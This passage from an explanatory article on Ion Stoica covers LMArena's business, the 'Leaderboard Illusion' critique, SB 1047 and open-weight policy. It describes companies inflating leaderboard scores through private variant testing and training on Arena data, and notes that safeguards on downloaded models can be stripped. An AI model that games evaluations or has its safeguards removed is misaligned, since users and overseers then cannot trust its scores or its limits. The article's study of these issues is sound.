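LMArena announced the seed round itself. The law firm Cooley gives the terms of the second round in *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) covers the third. UC Investments, an early backer, manages the University of California's money, so Stoica's employer has a financial interest in his company. Andy Konwinski, one of Stoica's co-founders at Databricks, is a part-owner of Laude Ventures, another early backer.

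In September 2025, LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI laboratories and other businesses detailed reports on how models perform with the site's users, along with samples of the underlying feedback. Annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web points out that customers pay for what they use, so the figure does not represent subscriptions that will renew. By June 2026, the site had over 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes. Visitors use leading models for free, and the company draws its reports and feedback samples from their votes and conversations.

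### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most thorough criticism came out in the same month as the company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, led the work with researchers from several universities. The team discloses that it began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. That gives Cohere a motive to criticize the leaderboard, but most of the findings rest on counts that others can check.

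The main complaint was about private testing. Providers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how each did, and publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because the highest score probably contains a lot of luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

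They also found that a few companies received most of the data. Models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while those of Reka, a small start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

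Such data can help a company train for the test. When the researchers raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, went from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks.

LMArena answered within weeks, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Some of its objections are good. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the jump in win rate does not show how human voters would respond. Singh and colleagues had also estimated the benefit of private testing by simulation, at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking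 to zero as new votes arrive. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an 11-point advantage raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 51.6%.

LMArena's other objections are weaker. It said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that publishes only its best score benefits from such noise. The company also put open models' share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting 8.8% by leaving most of them out. But the paper reports 29.7% for models with open weights and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. In response to the charge that its policy was unstated, LMArena pointed to rules published in March 2024 and said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, but it also promised that a future version of the rules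 would say so explicitly.

The larger disagreement is about the purpose of private testing, which LMArena argued helps companies find their best models and so benefits everyone. New votes will correct a lucky score, but not the score of a model that its maker selected or tuned to please the site's voters, because new voters will like it too. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, which puzzled people who tried it and found it worse than lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* (2025).

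LMArena changed its rules. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A provider that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the model is the one it will release, and LMArena removes the model if the released version differs. LMArena also keeps a public list of retired models and, since July 2025, has kept a log of changes to its method.

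Companies may still test several variants in private and withdraw them, and LMArena still shares the resulting conversations with the companies. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score and suggested limiting companies to three private variants at a time, but it has done neither.

### Ranking one's own customers

Felicis, which led the January 2026 round, says that the world's leading model developers, whose models LMArena ranks, also pay it for evaluations. Credit-rating agencies are in a similar position because the borrowers they rate pay them, and their generous ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis are often cited as a warning. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, Sacra argues that even the appearance of influence could damage LMArena, because its business depends on people believing that a place on the leaderboard can't be bought.

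LMArena has reason not to alter scores for its customers. A laboratory gains little from a high rank that nobody trusts, and LMArena would be risking a company worth $3.1 billion. It has also published its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders could notice if the scores did not follow from the votes. There is no evidence that it has altered a score for a customer.

The pressure is more likely to affect the rules. Private testing was already controversial when LMArena had nothing to sell, and it is now part of the paid business. Customers pay according to use, so a limit of three variants would probably cost LMArena revenue, and publishing every score would make the service less attractive to laboratories that want to keep poor results private. LMArena may sincerely believe that unlimited private testing is good for the field, but it now has a financial reason to believe it.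 The published data do not settle the matter, because they cover only a fraction of the votes and omit the scores of variants that were never released.

Competition offers little protection because Yupp, the only other start-up with a crowdsourced ranking, closed in March 2026. Stoica's position adds another conflict of interest, since he chairs both LMArena and Databricks, which sells access to models from several of the companies whose models LMArena ranks.

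## SB 1047, open models and Stoica's standing in AI policy

Stoica had spent his career giving software away and building companies on it, and this drew him into politics in 2024, when he joined the campaign against SB 1047. The California bill dealt with the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Opponents feared it would stop companies from releasing open models.

### What SB 1047 required

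SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, dealt with how companies develop AI systems, while most state bills on AI deal with what the systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, developers would have had to take precautions before training a model and again before releasing it, to prevent "critical harms" such as the spread of biological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

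The bill covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, as Gizmodo's *AI’s Future Hangs in the Balance With California Law* explains. Their developers had to follow a safety plan, take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms, and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Wiener said the state's attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe happened after a developer had skipped its safety evaluation or done nothing about a catastrophic risk.

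The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. According to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), it would have required developers to undergo annual audits and certify their compliance to a new state body under penalty of perjury. Wiener amended the bill after hearing from AI companies. In August he dropped the new body, the Frontier Model Division, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). Two other changes it lists addressed concerns about open models. Developers would have to shut down only the copies in their own possession, and they would not be responsible for an open model that someone else had altered so much that it was, in effect, a different one.

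OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed the bill, while xAI supported it and Anthropic came to support it late, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

### Stoica's part in the campaign

Stoica was already arguing for open AI in March 2024, when he and Dario Gil of IBM Research discussed it in an interview with Futurum Group, a technology analysis firm. In June he told Gizmodo that open source was "our best hope to stay ahead" because it would bring transparent safety tests, and that the alternative was to let a few powerful companies control AI in secret. That year he also wrote an article for The Economist with Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm campaigned hard against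 the bill.

In September Stoica was scheduled to appear with the bill's backers at two events. The AI Conference listed him on a panel with Wiener. Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024) announced an online debate for 12 September, with two speakers on each side, on whether the bill would do more good than harm. The speakers included Stoica, Lauren Wagner and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill. Stoica and Wagner signed a letter that month asking Newsom to veto the bill, so they presumably argued against it.

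Stoica's name is the first of 228 on the mid-September version of the letter, *Open Letter*. His Berkeley colleagues Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia are next, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, appears further down as a New York University professor. The count is slightly inflated, since anyone could sign through a form and at least four people appear twice. The very short letter calls for regulation "grounded in evidence" and predicts damage to open-source AI, investment and small businesses, but it does not discuss any provision of the bill.

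The veto letter's central sentence shares 26 consecutive words with a passage Goldman quotes from an earlier open letter, in which a16z warned that summer of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and entrepreneurship. Either the drafters copied a16z or both letters came from a common source. The overlap makes the veto letter weak evidence that 228 people had each thought the matter through, though it does not show who wrote the letter, and people often sign a text they did not write because they agree with it.

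The wider campaign against the bill was sometimes inaccurate. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists provisions that opponents had described wrongly, including the perjury clause, the shutdown duty and the range of developers covered. The veto letter does not repeat those errors, mainly because it contains few specifics.

### The case for open models

Stoica and his allies argue that open models are safer because many people can examine them. Casado told the US Senate in December 2023 that thousands of people, if not millions, search open code for flaws. That fairly describes popular open-source software, as Stoica has seen with Spark and Ray. But a model's weights, its trained parameters, are billions of numbers, which nobody can read for mistakes as a programmer reads code. Casado told the senators that the industry had solved this problem. A year later,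 Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Specifications* that even with all of a model's parameters, finding the root of a wrong answer is "far from trivial".

Outsiders can still find flaws in an open model by testing it, but fixing them is harder. When Spark has a security hole, its maintainers publish a new version and users want to install it. If an open model is good at helping people make weapons, those who want that help will keep the old copy. Wiener's amendment on shutdowns reflected this, since no developer can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. It removed an impossible demand but made the checks before release more important, because nobody could recall the model afterwards.

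LMArena, which Stoica chairs, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) along with a16z, Meta, Microsoft and others. The signatories accept that developers cannot recall or control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. The argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because a defender with a good model can find a security hole and close it first. It is weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to produce than a software patch.

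Another argument is that researchers need access to models. Gonzalez wrote under the veto letter that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", on which AI research depends, including safety research. Berkeley researchers have a stake in this because vLLM, their software for running models, is only useful to people who have a model's weights. The bill's supporters could answer that it left existing open models alone. Meta's Llama 3 was below the threshold, as Gizmodo confirmed in a correction, though a successor would probably have crossed it. By the end of 2024, Stoica and his co-authors put the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers would therefore have kept the models they had, but it was unclear whether companies would still release their newest ones.

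Liability could have discouraged open releases. Under the June version of the bill, someone who modified a model took over responsibility for it only after spending more than 25% of the original training cost, or more than $50 million for a model that cost $200 million to train. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for almost every altered copy. Wiener said that developers were not responsible for what was effectively a different model, but removing safeguards hardly makes a model different in that sense.

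Wiener answered, in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that people can already sue AI developers. They can, but the bill would have given the attorney general a new basis for suing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also signed the veto letter, objected that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable care, and that the safest guess would be to copy everyone else. Liability was the opponents' strongest argument. A company earns little directly from a model it gives away, so even a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit might persuade it to keep the model closed. Supporters can reply that if a developer can't show it took reasonable care against a risk of mass casualties, it should not release a model it can never take back.

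Many opponents wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, who studies AI at New York University, told Gizmodo that people will always find ways round a model's safeguards, however long the best researchers work on it. Regulating use makes sense for fraud or fake pornography, because the harm is limited and a court can punish the offender. California was also doing that. CSET's *California’s Approach to AI Governance* counts 18 AI-related laws that the state enacted in 2024. But punishment comes too late after an attack that kills thousands. And if people can always get round safeguards, there is more reason to check what a model can do before its weights become public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, supporting open weights where developers and governments can manage the risks and pay for monitoring and public preparedness.

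Two further arguments against the bill look weak in hindsight. Opponents said it would favour big companies with closed models, but OpenAI and Google, two such companies, opposed it. They also said it would let China take the lead. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers still narrowed the gap with American models to a few per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). This suggests that California's rules were not what was holding China back, though it does not prove that the bill would have been harmless. China's progress also weakens the case for such a bill, because California has little control over weights that a Chinese company has already published.

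### Evidence before regulation

On 24 September 2024, days before the veto, Stoica and 16 other researchers published a more careful statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They placed themselves between people who want strong rules against extreme risks and people who want no rules. They argued that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses.

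They wanted evidence about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. A model adds little if it repeats instructions that a would-be attacker could get from a search engine, but it may add a lot if it supplies a step the attacker could not have found or understood alone. They also proposed more transparency from developers, possibly with a register of capable models, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They called for technical defences and for less hostility between the camps. The work was to end in a blueprint that matched possible events, such as a model gaining a certain ability, with policy responses, so that people who disagree about whether something will happen could still agree on what to do if it does.

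*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this gets the order wrong. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, and some harms don't show up in the data before they happen. The space shuttle programme, for example, had many successful launches before the Challenger disaster. A government that waits for proof may therefore wait too long, and the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also found the proposed milestones too vague. One was a classification of AI risks, though other researchers had already published one.

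Casper and colleagues' remedy depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, while process rules govern how they work, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules early, because they produce the missing evidence with little burden. SB 1047 combined the two. Its safety plans were mostly process, but a developer also risked a lawsuit for releasing a dangerous model. Someone could therefore accept all of Casper and colleagues' argument and still have wanted a different bill.

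They also criticised five of the 17 authors, Stoica among them, for not disclosing their ties to companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 the 17 added a note that several of them had other affiliations, without specifying which.

In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three more published a new version of their proposals in the journal Science, which addressed much of this criticism. They acknowledged that industries had used "evidence" as an excuse for inaction. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require major AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers who probe models in good faith. They also disclosed their business interests, including Stoica's positions at Databricks and Anyscale, but not his part in LMArena, which had become a company that April.

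These ideas were close to what California was about to enact. After the veto, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) advised supporters of regulation to learn from the defeat. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder and drew on a report from an expert group that Newsom had set up, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. All three were Stoica's co-authors on the Science article.

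SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it creates no new liability for harm. Such liability had been the opponents' best objection to SB 1047. The Science article that Stoica signed has a lot in common with SB 53, though his signature is not an endorsement of the law.

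In June 2025 the experts' report found growing evidence that AI models could help novices with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Such findings strengthen the case for firmer rules under the standard Stoica endorsed in 2024.

### Reliability as an engineering problem

Stoica's technical work on making AI dependable addresses more everyday failures. In *Specifications*, published in December 2024, Stoica and colleagues discuss a customer-service chatbot that gave an Air Canada passenger the wrong refund policy, which the airline then had to honour, and another that agreed to sell a Chevrolet for $1. They blame such failures largely on vague instructions. Other branches of engineering became reliable by describing exactly what each part should do, and the paper proposes doing the same for systems built on language models.

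A full description of a task includes a "statement specification", which sets out what the task is, and a "solution specification", which sets out how to check the result. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" supplies its own check, because an answer can be put back into the equation to see whether the result is zero, as it is for −1, 0 and 1. "Will AGI happen by 2027?" lacks a clear version of either specification, because people disagree about what artificial general intelligence is and have no clear way to grade an answer. The car dealer's chatbot falls between these two examples. Its owner could have set a minimum price and had a program check each offer against it before the customer saw the offer.

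Stoica and his co-authors argue that with good specifications, engineers can verify a system, find its faults, build it from separate parts, reuse those parts, and let it make decisions without a person watching. They point out that OpenAI's o1 model made its most impressive gains in problem-solving and reasoning, where answers are easier to check.

This programme is sensible for accidents but helps less with the harms that SB 1047 was about. A model that helps someone design a weapon may be meeting that user's specification. The developer would need to specify what the model must never do for anyone, but in biology or chemistry the same answer can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also remove the developer's checks around the model.

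### Expertise and interests

The computing threshold is the part of the debate closest to Stoica's own field. Suppose a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $139 million, and a model of that size would have been covered. If the price of computing then halved, the same training run would cost about $69 million and fall outside the bill, which applied only above $100 million, although the model would be just as capable. The $100 million condition would have protected most start-ups, though many feared that the bill would cover more and more of them as AI advanced. The computing threshold also did not count inference, although models such as o1 improve their answers by doing more of it.

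Stoica has the expertise to speak on such matters, and Bommasani and colleagues were right that nobody had solid evidence for the particular numbers. Casper and colleagues reply that a crude threshold may be the only practical one until governments can test models themselves, and that a mistake in applying process rules leads to some unnecessary paperwork. Whether to accept that argument is a policy judgement, which knowing how to run a cluster does not settle.

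Stoica also knows as well as anyone how open-source projects attract users, find faults and support companies. This experience applies only partly to open models, for the reasons given earlier about reading and recalling weights. It is little help in judging how likely a terrorist is to use a model to make a pathogen, or how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

His financial interests align with his opinions. Databricks and Anyscale help customers adapt and run models, so they benefit from a steady supply of free ones. Andreessen Horowitz invested early in both companies and co-led LMArena's first funding round in 2025. One of the firm's partners sat on the board of Mistral, which develops open models, and three people from the firm signed the veto letter.

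Stoica signed the letter as "Professor, UC Berkeley", with no company named, as did Zaharia, another Databricks founder. Gizmodo and both September events mentioned Stoica's business ties. But Newsom, the reader who most needed to know about them, would have seen three Berkeley professors at the top of the letter's list of signatories.

None of this makes Stoica's arguments wrong, and he was releasing his research software for free long before anyone proposed to regulate AI models. In a lecture at Columbia University, he called for open data, code and evaluation as well as open weights, according to Columbia Engineering's *Ion Stoica Highlights Open Source Efficiency Across AI Stack*. Most companies that release open models do not release all of these, and his own businesses do not need them to. Supporters of SB 1047 also had ties to AI companies. Hendrycks advised xAI, one of the few AI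 companies to back the bill.

Stuart Russell, who also teaches computer science at Berkeley, disagreed with Stoica. Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, names him among the bill's supporters, with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A year later Russell urged Newsom to sign SB 53, complaining that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Russell has spent years studying how people could keep control of very capable AI, so his views on the danger of losing that control deserve more weight than Stoica's, though Stoica knows more about what makes an open project work. Neither specializes in biological weapons, the danger that the case against releasing weights relies on most.
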